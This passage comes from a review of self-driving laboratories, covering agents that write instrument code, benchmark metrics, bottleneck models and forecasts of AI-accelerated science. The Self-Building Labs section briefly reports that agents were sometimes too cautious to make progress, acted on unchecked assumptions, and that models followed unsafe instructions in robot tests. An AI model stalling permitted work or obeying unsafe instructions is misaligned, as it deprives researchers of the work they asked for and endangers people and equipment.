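Few real-world values of R are available. Participants at *ThinkFactory 2025* (2025), a workshop on SDLs, called for clearer benchmarks to demonstrate the value of SDLs. Whatever R is today, lowering it would help most in exploratory research, where protocols change often. If each change cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, the system could pay for itself even with a change every 63 experiments, though only after an enormous number of experiments. With a change every 1,000 experiments, it would break even after about 13,300 experiments.

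### Agents that write their own instrument programs

Language models already do some of this work. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, ChatGPT wrote the control code in small pieces, and a person reviewed and tested each one. Newer agents need much less supervision.

In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 a robot arm and ordinary laboratory instruments. One was a potentiostat, which applies a voltage to a sample and measures the current. The agent had no code for this instrument, so it read the manufacturer's help files and an example script, then wrote a program. It completed its first measurement 14.5 minutes into the run, not counting waits for the operator. The whole session cost $10.43 in model fees.

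The hot plate had no computer interface, so the arm turned its knob while a camera read the display. This setup needed no driver, but a machine with a direct connection would set the temperature faster.

The agent saved its programs and facts about the equipment for later sessions. When it found that about 0.8 grams of water arrived after it had stopped pouring, it stored a rule to stop that much earlier. In the next two runs it filled each dish correctly in a single pour. The agent and robot's working time fell by 22% to 59% from the first run of a task to the last, mostly because the agent had less to work out and program.

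In the last task, the agent combined these programs to make and test two samples of a conductive gel. The work took 3 hours 39 minutes, excluding waits for the operator, and cost $36.21 in model fees. The samples' conductivities were 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, compared with 0.71 for a gel the researchers made by hand.

People had written the software that checked every movement for safety, and an operator stood by to refill liquids, exchange vessels and move the potentiostat's cables. In one comparison run, started without the saved programs, the robot cracked a mould and the operator stopped it. Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once, on one bench, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

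### Self-Building Labs

In work that appeared in October 2026 and was revised in November, Bai and colleagues in Toronto and Amsterdam set out to automate nearly all of the reconfiguration. A researcher gives the system a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and details of the instruments. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra work out which abilities are missing and try to develop them.

They first build a digital twin, a three-dimensional simulation of the laboratory with moving doors and drawers. The simulated instruments accept the same commands as the real ones, so the agents can test a program in the twin and then send it to the real equipment.

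Broad movements often transferred directly, but the twin was not accurate enough for tight fits, so the arm used a force sensor for these. If a plate met resistance too early while the arm was lowering it into a holder, the arm stopped and tried small sideways shifts until the force dropped. Reasoning through every movement was too slow for the chemistry, so the system saved successful sequences as ordinary scripts. The agent intervened again only when conditions arose that a script did not cover.

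Fixed guardrails limit the robot's speed and stop it after unexpected contact, and a person can halt the whole experiment. In a simulated collision with a drawer, the force after one second was 7.0 newtons with the stop-on-contact rule and 20.1 newtons without it. Bai and colleagues say such limits must not depend on the model's judgement, because GPT-6 Astra and other models have followed unsafe instructions in tests on real robots.

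The main physical test was a quantum-dot synthesis. The system wrote a protocol of 236 commands for a liquid handler, which filled a 96-well plate with 48 mixtures, each in two wells. An arm then took 19 robotic stages to carry the plate to a sealing machine, set it down to change its grip, and load it into a reader. The reader held the plate at 60°C for eight hours and measured the light from each well. This was a single planned screen, so it did not test whether the system could use the results to choose another experiment.

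Much of the integration was already in place. Every instrument had a documented network interface, and the system added what was missing, such as finer control of the arm's joints. People prepared the chemical stocks, pipetted them into the source plate, told the system what was available, and approved its plan.

The work can be very physical. To load a plate into a chromatograph, an instrument that separates mixtures, the gripper first had to open a drawer. The researchers fitted two magnets so the gripper could pull the drawer, but the magnets came apart before it had opened fully. The agent tried other methods in the twin and settled on hooking one finger behind the front panel. The plate then had to fit into a holder with only 0.19 millimetres of clearance on each side in one direction.

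In another test, the system designed and 3D-printed a missing vial holder, and a robot arm installed it. The system can therefore make some simple hardware as well as software.

An agent working on the Amsterdam group's RoboChem-Flex took about 90 minutes to build a digital twin and a model of the 28 fluid channels. After calibration, the model predicted when liquid would reach the reactor's outlet to within 1.4 seconds, for journeys of five to ten minutes. The agent then ran ten light-driven reactions. One failed during preparation, and in another the liquid broke into fragments in the tubing. An operator had to help find the right depth for the needle because the agent could not determine it from the camera images.

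Bai and colleagues also report that, during development, some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not detect whether a step had worked. Agents sometimes acted on unchecked assumptions or were too cautious to make progress, and people had to settle disagreements between agents.

The most ambitious demonstrations took place only in simulation. These include fitting a flow-chemistry system into a sealed glovebox, preparing six vials with several robots at different workstations, and carrying samples between floors of a building. Bai and colleagues have not measured how many engineering hours the system saves, and their project page lists this as a question for future tests.

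### Will coding agents absorb the work?

One view is that integration is mostly software work that has lacked programmers. Drivers, data conversion and scheduling are all code, and a good agent can read a manual and test its program on the instrument within minutes. The potentiostat result strongly supports this view, because missing APIs and unfamiliar standards are much smaller obstacles if a research group can get a working driver for about ten dollars.

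The opposing view is that the physical work was always harder than the code. Someone still has to mount the holder, connect the tubing and notice when liquid clings to the pipette tip. Experienced staff often know how to do this without having written it down. The operator's tasks in Xu and colleagues' study were almost all physical, and so were several of the problems in Toronto and Amsterdam.

Agents can learn some of this unwritten knowledge, however. A technician learns from practice to stop pouring a little early, and Xu and colleagues' agent learned to do the same from a balance. The force sensor in Toronto likewise gave the agent information that the cameras had missed. Agents can take over such skills when an instrument measures whether each attempt worked and failed attempts waste little time or material. They will have more trouble where a fault leaves no trace in the data, or where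 each mistake destroys a scarce sample. King argues that language models reduce the need for task-specific software but raise the standard of reliability, because a wrong command can damage equipment.

Agents will probably soon do most of the programming, while people continue to do much of the physical installation and final validation. If half the cost of each $50,000 change is programming and agents do it for almost nothing, a system that changes every 1,000 experiments breaks even after about 18,200 experiments instead of 33,300. The cost of the remaining physical work would still prevent a system from ever breaking even if it changed more often than about every 312 experiments, compared with every 625 without agents.

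The even split is an assumption. Researchers could measure the real split by having engineers and agents each make the same change to the same laboratory and counting the hours people spend in each case, including time supervising the agents and repairing what they break.

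## How much faster self-driving laboratories have been shown to be

Whether an SDL is worth the labour of building it depends partly on how much it speeds up research. Claims about speed can refer to three quantities: the number of experiments a laboratory completes per day, the number it needs to reach a result, and the time from asking a question to having a confirmed answer. Robots mainly increase the first, and software that chooses experiments reduces the second. The A-Lab's claimed 100-fold speed, for example, is based on samples processed per day.

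An invented example shows how much the choice of which quantity to measure matters. A chemist runs two experiments a day and needs 120 randomly chosen experiments to find a good recipe. A robot runs 20 experiments a day, and an algorithm reduces the number needed from 120 to 20. Preparing the experiments and confirming the result each take 30 days in every case.

| | Experiments per day | Experiments needed | Days of searching | Days in total |
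|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, random choice | 2 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Robot, random choice | 20 | 120 | 6 | 66 |
| Robot and algorithm | 20 | 20 | 1 | 61 |

The robot and the algorithm together make the search 60 times as fast, but the whole project only about twice as fast. The last row also depends on each result coming back in time to guide the next choice. If the robot ran all 20 experiments at the same time, the algorithm could not learn from any of them until the end.

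### Acceleration and enhancement factors

The acceleration factor (AF) and the enhancement factor (EF) both describe the search alone. To calculate them, researchers run one campaign with the method they are testing and another with a reference method:

AF = experiments the reference method needs to reach a target ÷ experiments the tested method needs

EF = best result of the tested method after n experiments ÷ best result of the reference method after n experiments

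In the example above, random sampling needs 120 experiments and the algorithm 20, so AF is 6. If the best yield after 20 experiments is 80% with the algorithm and 64% with random sampling, EF is 1.25.

AF depends heavily on the target. If a share p of all possible conditions meets the target, random sampling has a 50% chance of success after n experiments when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.5. For n = 120, p is about 0.6%. If the researchers raise the target so that only 0.1% of conditions meet it, random sampling needs about 693 experiments for the same chance of success. If the algorithm needs 40, its AF rises from 6 to 17, even though the algorithm is unchanged.

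EF depends more on the material. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that EF against random sampling cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the median result. If the median recipe yields 50% and the best possible one yields 90%, the limit is 1.8. EF can also change with the units. For example, 20°C is numerically twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in kelvin differ by less than 4%.

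### A median of six, with a wide spread

Adesiji and colleagues searched the Scopus database for "self-driving lab" and found 111 studies. Only 40% of them made a direct attempt to benchmark performance. The review lists 33 AFs, which range from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. It leaves out tests on purely mathematical functions, but most of the figures still come from computers replaying or modelling experiments. Sorting the list by type of evidence gives:

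| Source of the results | AFs listed | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New physical experiments | 7 | 2.5 | 18 | 56 |
| Simulated campaigns on existing experimental data | 19 | 1.3 | 5 | 100 |
| Computer models of materials or devices | 7 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 25 |

The physical experiments have the highest median, but it is based on only seven figures, three of them from one line of work on the toughness of barrel-shaped structures. Two of those three describe the same comparison with a grid search. AF is 18 if the target is the best structure in the grid, and 56 if it is the best one the optimiser found within a time budget. The researchers tested each of the grid's 600 designs three times, and both AFs are consistent with counting all 1,800 tests. Counting each design once would reduce them to 6 and about 19.

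The AF of 100 comes from a simulation. MacLeod and colleagues built a model from their data on palladium films, and in that model 100 experiments chosen by optimisation did as well as 10,000 chosen at random.

Acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of variables, because the possible combinations multiply and random search soon becomes impractical. But they vary widely even among problems with the same number of variables, and those reported for four variables range from 1.4 to 100.

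EF typically peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for a problem with four variables. It then declines, because the results of random sampling keep improving while the optimiser's results have little room left to improve. Most peaks lie between 1 and 2. The much larger values in the literature, up to 23, come from studies that compare the number of good candidates found instead of the quality of the best one.

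### Why the baseline matters

Adesiji and colleagues describe the median as a sixfold gain over random sampling, but only 19 of the 33 AFs use random sampling as the reference, and their median is 5. Another six compare an optimiser with a grid or a Latin hypercube, a design that divides each variable's range into slices and tests every slice once. Six more compare one algorithm with another, and two involve people.

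Few scientists would choose experiments at random. An expert starts near recipes that have worked before, and a good statistical design avoids testing nearly the same conditions twice. If an algorithm has an AF of 6 against random sampling and an expert has an AF of 4 for the same target, the algorithm's AF against the expert is only 6/4, or 1.5.

The count can also leave out experiments that the optimiser relied on. Smart Dope, an SDL for quantum dots, has a listed AF of 37.5 against a Latin hypercube. Its operators first ran 150 experiments in that design, and the best dots had a quantum yield of 151%. (Yields above 100% are possible because these dots can emit two photons for each one they absorb.) The optimiser then reached 158%, an EF of 1.05, in four experiments, which gives the AF of 150 ÷ 4 = 37.5. But it had learned from the first 150, so reaching 158% took 154 experiments in total.

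Most of these studies tested Bayesian optimisation, which is now becoming the baseline for testing other methods. In Qin and colleagues' colour testbed, the language-model agent's AF relative to Bayesian optimisation ranged from 1.5 to at least 4.4. Cissé and colleagues also got better results from a language model combined with Bayesian optimisation than from Bayesian optimisation alone. Some studies still use random baselines. *MADE* (2026), a simulated search for stable materials, reports an AF of 6.4 for a generative model paired with a fast energy predictor, relative to a generator that proposes materials at random. A twofold gain over a good optimiser may be as large an advance as a sixfold gain over random choice.

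### Comparisons with human experts

In the largest comparison that Adesiji and colleagues describe, a Bayesian optimiser and 50 expert chemists chose conditions for a reaction whose yields researchers had already measured. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average. It consistently exceeded 99% yield within its 100 experiments, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The chemists' early lead would matter in a field where each experiment takes a week.

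In a simulation of an easier problem, choosing a single synthesis temperature, people needed 13 or 14 trials and a well-tuned optimiser needed ten. Experts do not always beat random search. For one set of battery electrolytes, the review lists random search as 1.3 times as fast as a human, and an optimiser as six times as fast as random search.

The Liverpool catalyst study is a physical test. Yeow and colleagues gave a team of chemists and a language model the same robot, the same early data and 160 experiments each, and ran the model's campaign twice. They then measured the best catalyst from each campaign 15 more times:

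| Who chose the experiments | Hydrogen, micromoles per hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 126 | 8 |
| Language model, first run | 117 | 17 |
| Language model, second run | 103 | 15 |

The chemists clearly beat the second run, but their small lead over the first could be due to chance. Möller and colleagues report that the language model's campaign had twice the chemists' experimental throughput, yet it produced weaker catalysts. One team of chemists and two runs of the model are too few to show which would usually win.

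In all these comparisons, people and software chose from the same data or used the same equipment. The comparisons therefore measure the value of better choices, not the difference between an SDL and a conventional laboratory.

### Seven measures of performance

*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) proposed that every study of a self-driving laboratory report seven performance metrics. Abolhasani explained in NC State's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* that research teams were using "autonomous" in different senses and reporting different parts of their work, which made their laboratories hard to compare.

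| Measure | What a study should report |
|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | Which steps of the loop need a person |
| Operational lifetime | How long the system can run, with and without help |
| Throughput | Experiments per hour, including measurement |
| Experimental precision | How much repeated experiments vary |
| Material usage | Amounts per experiment, including hazardous and expensive materials |
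| Accessible parameter space | The range of conditions the system can make and measure |
| Optimisation efficiency | Performance against a reference such as random sampling |

They ask for both theoretical and demonstrated figures for lifetime and throughput. Their own system, AlphaFlow, could in theory take 1,200 measurements an hour, but it took about 100 with the slow reactions they studied. It ran unassisted for two days, limited by an ingredient that decayed, and for up to a month when someone replaced that ingredient.

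When a laboratory's precision is measured by repeating an experiment, Volk and Abolhasani recommend running a random experiment before each repeat. If the laboratory repeats one experiment ten times in a row, the conditions are steadier than in a real campaign, where each experiment follows a different one.

Researchers who checked 17 published studies found that 65% had no comparison with another algorithm and 71% had no data on precision. They also found no clear link between the number of variables and the number of experiments a system needed to reach its optimum. Problems with more variables should take more experiments, so they suspect that many campaigns stopped short of the true optimum.

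Researchers have only partly adopted these measures. In Adesiji and colleagues' review, 40% of studies included benchmarks, close to the 35% in this earlier sample, though the two teams selected and judged studies differently. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026), a study of thin films, reports both AF and EF but warns that the values describe only that campaign. Some recent papers report time and cost much more fully. Möller and colleagues, for example, break a five-day campaign into running and idle hours. But *Return on Experiment* (2026) argues that evaluations still concentrate on the best yield and the number of experiments. It proposes dividing the information gained, such as the reduction in a model's uncertainty, by the cost of gaining it. This would give credit to an experiment that rules out a bad region, which AF and EF do not.

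### Noise and false positives

Volk and Abolhasani conclude that high throughput often cannot make up for imprecise experiments. They simulated searches over six variables with three levels of random error, and the best results got worse as the error grew. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise delayed an optimiser most when good results occupied a small, sharply bounded region.

Precision can vary greatly within one laboratory. Across 912 experiments on the Liverpool robot, 0.3% of liquid doses were wrong by a full dispensing step or more, compared with 28% of solid doses. The language model received the amounts actually dispensed. An optimiser that received only the intended amounts would have linked some results to mixtures that were never made.

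Noise also exaggerates the best result. If 100 recipes are equally good and measurements vary by 10%, the highest reading will typically be about 25% too high. AF and EF normally use the best observed result, so a lucky reading can make a search appear to reach its target early. Repeating promising experiments corrects this but leaves fewer experiments for new recipes. The Liverpool chemists tested only 88 different recipes in their 160 experiments.

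When successes are rare, as in drug screening, false hits can outnumber real ones. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 candidates, of which 1% are true hits. The test detects 90% of true hits and gives a false alarm for 5% of the others. It finds 9 of the 10 true hits but also flags about 50 of the 990 failures, so only 9 of about 59 apparent hits are real. In general:

Share of apparent hits that are real = hs ÷ [hs + (1 − h)f]

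Here h is the share of candidates that are true hits, s is the share of true hits the test detects (its sensitivity), and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Apparent hits | Real hits among them | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| Twice as many tests | 117 | 18 | 15% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 19 | 9 | 48% |
| Better choices make true hits six times as common | 101 | 54 | 53% |
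| Second test of every apparent hit | 11 | 8 | 77% |

Doubling the throughput doubles both the real and the false hits, and someone has to sort them out. A second test removes most of the false hits with only 59 extra experiments, provided the errors are independent. But an impure ingredient or a wrong reference pattern can produce the same false result every time. Avoiding this requires a different kind of measurement or a fresh sample from another laboratory.

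### Confirmed findings per dollar

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* proposes measuring confirmed findings per unit of budget and the share of findings presented as confirmed that are not. The review warns that AF can rise while confirmed findings per unit of resources fall, for example if a laboratory switches to an easier test or leaves set-up and human labour out of the count. As an example of the second measure, the A-Lab team's re-analysis left four of 40 reported successes (10%) inconclusive. The proposed standard is stricter because it requires fresh evidence, so re-analysing the original X-ray patterns would not count.

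The review also outlines an experiment that could separate the contributions of software and machines. Researchers would randomly assign similar campaigns to four groups, each pairing a standard or adaptive way of choosing experiments with basic or improved equipment. Every group would have the same budget, which would also have to cover confirming its results.

No published study appears to have compared how many independently confirmed findings laboratories produce per dollar or per year with and without an SDL. Möller and colleagues compared the costs of two campaigns, but both used the same automated platform. The Liverpool group repeated its best results, but in its own laboratory. A full comparison would have to include the cost of building and changing the SDL, failed campaigns, and the time other laboratories spent checking the results.

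A shared SDL with more applicants than places could provide a cheaper test. Its managers could choose by lottery among equally good proposals, then compare, a few years later, how many confirmed findings the winners and losers had produced and at what cost.

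## Whether purpose-built automation can keep pace with AI-driven research

Two simple models, one for a single project and one for a whole field, show how much faster research becomes when only some of its steps speed up.

### Amdahl's law for a single project

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where it gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a program:

S = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of a project's original time that machines can speed up, s is how many times faster they do that part, and S is the speed-up of the whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and machines do 60 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.6 days, but the other 40 days remain, so the project is about 2.5 times as fast.

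| Share of time automated | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Automating more of the steps soon becomes more important than speeding up those already automated. Machines that are ten times as fast as people at steps that originally took 90% of the total time save more time than infinitely fast machines at steps that took 60%.

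The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the work stays the same. Real projects often violate both assumptions. A team can prepare one experiment while another runs, and it may use the time it saves to run extra experiments instead of finishing early. A good enough simulation can also remove a slow step that the formula treats as fixed.

### Thinking and experiments as complements

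For a whole field, let C be the amount of thinking (ideas, planning and analysis) and E the amount of experimental work, both set to 1 today. If each is of little use without the other, a simple formula for research output is:

R = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/E)

If AI multiplies C by 1,000 and experiments stay as they are, R is 1 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.5), or about 2. If automation also multiplies E by 10, R is about 20. Research can therefore speed up a great deal even if experiments don't grow as fast as thinking, but R can never exceed twice E.

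In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones develops a general version of this model, in which people or machines can do each of many research tasks. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he said his research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor suggests that science and invention combine their inputs in roughly this way. He expects that AI will be good at coming up with ideas and that experimentation will be the bottleneck. As a parallel, he noted that computing per dollar has improved by a factor of about 10¹⁷ in five decades, while economy-wide productivity has only tripled.

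In Jones's 2025 model, a laboratory can also move money between tasks, which improves the outlook without any robots. If thinking becomes almost free, a laboratory that used to spend half its budget on it can pay for twice as many experiments. E is then 2, and R is about 4 instead of 2. The same applies to time, because researchers who no longer have to analyse data and write papers can spend that time on experiments.

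The answer depends heavily on how easily thinking can replace experiments. With half the tasks in each group, Jones's general formula is R = (0.5C^θ + 0.5E^θ)^(1/θ). A lower θ means stronger bottlenecks. Setting θ = −1 gives the formula above, and as θ approaches zero, R approaches the square root of C × E.

| Strength of bottlenecks | R with C × 1,000 | R with C × 1,000 and E × 10 |
|---|---|---|
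| Very strong (θ = −3) | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| Strong (θ = −1) | 2.0 | 19.8 |
| Weak (θ near 0) | 31.6 | 100 |

Simulation can move a field down this table. AlphaFold did this for the narrow problem of predicting a protein's shape, but only after experimenters had deposited the structures it was trained on. Cells are much harder to simulate. Niko McCarty wrote in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024) that nobody could tell whether a given plant gene would produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it.

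Better choice of experiments instead makes each one count for more, as if E had risen. If the median published acceleration factor of 6 applied to a whole field, R would be about 12 with C at 1,000. That is probably too generous, because the median comes mostly from comparisons with random search.

### What sets the length of an experiment

Automation can raise E only if it removes whatever is delaying experiments. Some experiments are slow because someone has to measure, mix, move and load the samples, and often has to be in the building at the right moment. Others wait for an instrument that many groups share. Some also depend on a process that runs at its own pace, such as a culture growing, a battery ageing or a patient responding to a drug.

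There seems to be no good measurement of how research time divides among these causes across a whole field. Records from single laboratories show how much it can vary. The table applies Amdahl's law to three cases from earlier sections, assuming that the delay in the second column disappeared completely:

| Case | Delay removed | Time before | Time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-driven reaction campaign run by an agent | Idle equipment | 128 hours | 34 hours | 3.8 |
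| Colour-mixing run | Moving samples | 8 h 12 min | 5 h 10 min | 1.6 |
| A-Lab under nitrogen, one sample | All robotic handling | 22 h 16 min | 21 h | 1.06 |

In the first case, most of the time was spent waiting for people. Machines that can work unattended would remove much of that delay even if they worked no faster than a person. In the A-Lab, by contrast, the furnace takes nearly all the time, so a perfect humanoid robot would produce each sample only 6% quicker.

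Waiting for an instrument is mainly a problem of money and scheduling. A laboratory can shorten the wait for a plate reader by buying another one. Software that needs fewer measurements is especially useful at synchrotrons, because a country can't quickly build a second one.

Processes that run at their own pace are the hardest to speed up. McCarty gives typical figures for molecular biology. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which most experiments in the field require, takes up to a week. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, but human cells divide only about once a day. Animal studies can take months, and human trials can take years.

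Running experiments in parallel only partly makes up for their slowness. If an experiment takes five days, a laboratory can run at most 73 in a row in a year. Running 1,000 at a time would produce 73,000 results, but still in only 73 rounds, and the laboratory can use what it learns only between rounds. That is enough for screening a list of compounds, but may be too few for problems where each result determines what to test next.

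Researchers can also switch to faster biological processes. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or copying genes without living cells. DNA sequencing made a similar switch when machines began copying DNA on a glass slide instead of in bacterial colonies. Such inventions depend on thinking, so over several years abundant AI research could shorten some of the delays that limit it today.

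### Faster screening and fewer drugs per dollar

Drug companies have used purpose-built machines to speed up experiments for decades, and their record is discouraging. Jack Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. He called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law backwards. Over the same period, screening, sequencing and crystallography became orders of magnitude cheaper.

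If slow laboratory experiments had been the main bottleneck, the number of drugs per dollar should have risen. Scannell blames, among other causes, competition from a growing stock of cheap generics, which leads companies to turn to diseases that are harder to treat. Generics now fill more than 90% of American prescriptions. Society also accepts less risk to patients than it did in the 1950s.

Scannell's other main explanation concerns the tests used to choose compounds. Companies choose compounds by their effects on cells or animals, and about 90% of the projects that reach human trials fail. He uses the term "predictive validity" for how well a test's ranking of compounds matches the ranking they would have in patients.

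A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company screens many compounds, picks the one with the highest score, and the scores follow a bell curve. The best of 10,000 will typically score about 3.85 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.86. To get the winner's expected benefit in patients, multiply by the correlation between the test and the patients' response:

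| Compounds screened | Correlation with patients' response | Winner's expected benefit (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Here a slightly better test helps as much as screening 100 times as many compounds. Scannell and Bosley (2016) reached a similar result in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, using a more detailed model of drug discovery.

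Drug research is an imperfect test of automation, though, because the falling trend reflects both the difficulty of the science and competition from generics. The trend might also have been steeper without the new machines. The decline stopped in about 2010. Annual approvals, previously between 20 and 30, have since roughly doubled, although many of the new drugs are for rare diseases and so reach fewer patients. Scannell credits genetics with much of the change, because a disease caused by a single faulty gene is easier to reproduce in a laboratory. In Lubroth's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he described productivity since 2010 as roughly flat.

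Scannell told Lubroth that speed is very powerful when the test is good, but that feeding AI data from bad tests only raises "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". In the formula for R, E should therefore count only experiments that predict what researchers care about.

Automation could also help improve the tests. One way to check a disease model is to try it on many drugs whose effects in people are already known. Scannell says academics seldom do this because the work is tedious and rarely leads to prominent papers. Companies hesitate to pay for it because competitors can copy whatever drug target a better model reveals. Purpose-built machines are best at tedious, repetitive work, so this looks like a good use of public money.

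### Amodei's tenfold forecast

The best-known optimistic forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. The system has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to do. He guessed that it would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, about ten times the normal pace.

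Amodei doesn't assume that thinking can replace experiments. His list of limiting factors begins with the speed of the outside world and also includes missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and social constraints, and physics. He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments must be run in sequence and each takes a certain amount of time. With C at 1,000 in the formula for R, a tenfold gain takes about five times as much experimental work, or experiments five times as informative. A hundredfold gain takes more than 50 times as much experimental work.

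He expects so large a gain mainly because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, and he argues that they have depended more on ingenuity than on long experiments. For example, the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR had been known since the 1980s, but biologists took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. The same researchers also tend to make several of these discoveries.

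The history of CRISPR supports him less than it seems to. The neglected observation looks valuable now, but in the 1980s it was one of thousands, and biologists would have had to test many of the others to find it. AI could make better guesses about which to try. The central disagreement is about how much better, and a list of successes can't settle it because it leaves out the promising ideas that failed.

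McCarty, replying to Amodei, accepts the goal but argues that many of the bottlenecks are physical. He would start by making common methods faster and cheaper. The price of making DNA, for instance, fell from about $20 a base in 2000 to about $0.10, but had stopped falling by 2020. A designed protein of 1,000 amino acids needs a gene of 3,000 bases, which costs hundreds of dollars. At that price, a laboratory that can test 10,000 proteins a week may not be able to afford the DNA for them.

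Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from drugs that barely work, since a small benefit takes a large study to detect. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. Scannell thinks people who promise to cure all disease within a decade misjudge the kind of problem it is. He says engineers could reach the Moon given enough money, but better medicine needs regulation, markets and working practices to change together. He compares AI in drug research to the first electric factories, whose owners replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the old belts and shafts. The large gains came 20 or 30 years later, after they had rebuilt the factories.

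### Narrow machines, flexible robots and people

People who expect narrow automation to be enough can point to sequencing, where engineers changed the experiment until machines could do it. Automating a measurement this way requires only enough demand to repay the cost, and many research questions can share one method. People can do the remaining work, provided that each experiment requires less and less human labor.

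Some people who build these systems are very confident. King wrote in August 2026 that machines can already do each component of science and that the remaining problem is integrating them. He thinks the field is ahead of schedule in its goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Sisson, "I don't think people know what's about to hit them." Both have spent years working on self-driving laboratories, so they know the technology well but also have a stake in its success.

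One argument for flexible robots is that each laboratory does many procedures only a few times. A purpose-built system may never pay for itself on these, because the cost of changing it cancels the savings. The steps left unautomated also limit how much a whole project can speed up (Amdahl's law). If narrow machines cover 60% of a project's time and the rest is irregular bench work, the project runs about 2.5 times as fast as it did originally. A robot that raised the share to 90% would make it five to nine times as fast. According to *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence*, in the investors' newsletter Techpolitik, the companies Medra AI and Zeon Systems are betting on general-purpose robots so that they won't have to integrate each instrument separately.

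A story from the biologist Sam Rodriques, which McCarty quotes, suggests that dexterity alone won't be enough. A project in Rodriques's laboratory kept failing because a chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques argued that to catch this, a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an unexpected oily film. But his own team needed six months to find the cause. A camera over the plate or a routine control sample might have caught the fault sooner, and neither requires a robot with hands.

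The argument for flexible robots is also weaker where the remaining 40% is waiting, because a robot can't make cells divide faster. Flexible robots would help most with short exploratory experiments, where a person now spends most of the day setting up something new. The alternative there is usually a person at the bench, and AI that takes over desk work makes more people available. Robots become more valuable as that supply of people runs out. If the number of experiments rises tenfold and each still needs ten minutes of irregular handling, a laboratory needs ten times as many people or robots to do it.

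The third group, which includes Scannell, thinks validation and trials matter more than either kind of machine. This is convincing for new medicines, but much less so for research where a quick measurement can confirm the result. A chemist who wants a brighter quantum dot, for example, can measure its brightness directly. Even in medicine, faster laboratory work could improve the candidates that enter trials, and a drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial.

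The evidence favours purpose-built automation in fields where many experiments share the same steps and a quick test predicts the result that matters. In those fields, these machines, people to tend them and better choices of experiments seem able to provide the roughly fivefold increase in experimental work that a tenfold gain would need. That increase is much less likely in animal research, where it would require five times as many animals and the space to keep them, and each study would still take months.

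### Growth forecasts and weak links

Economists have applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after automation removes the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back all the others. He therefore expects the large gains to come late. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, cites his reasoning as grounds for expecting a modest effect on growth for ten or twenty years, even if AI keeps improving rapidly.

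Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people doing comparable tasks. The main benefit of automating a task is therefore that productivity in it starts to grow at the machines' faster rate. A pipetting robot that is no faster than a technician today can still be worth having if its successors get better every year.

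Critics mostly dispute the timing. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) notes that economists forecast output only about 4% higher by 2040, and says they differ from AI researchers largely because the two groups disagree about how serious bottlenecks are. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, because he expects automation to arrive much sooner. These forecasts cover factories, shops and hospitals as well as laboratories, so a few fields of science could move very fast even if many sectors of the economy are slow.

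Research on AI itself shows that experiments can be a bottleneck even when they involve no physical handling. These experiments run on computer chips, and so do the AI systems that might design them. As Inference Magazine points out in *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips has to divide them between the experiments and the AI systems. If the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, it makes sense to give all the chips to the experiments. In both AI research and laboratory science, more thinking helps only if it leads to better experiments.

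### Where the money is going

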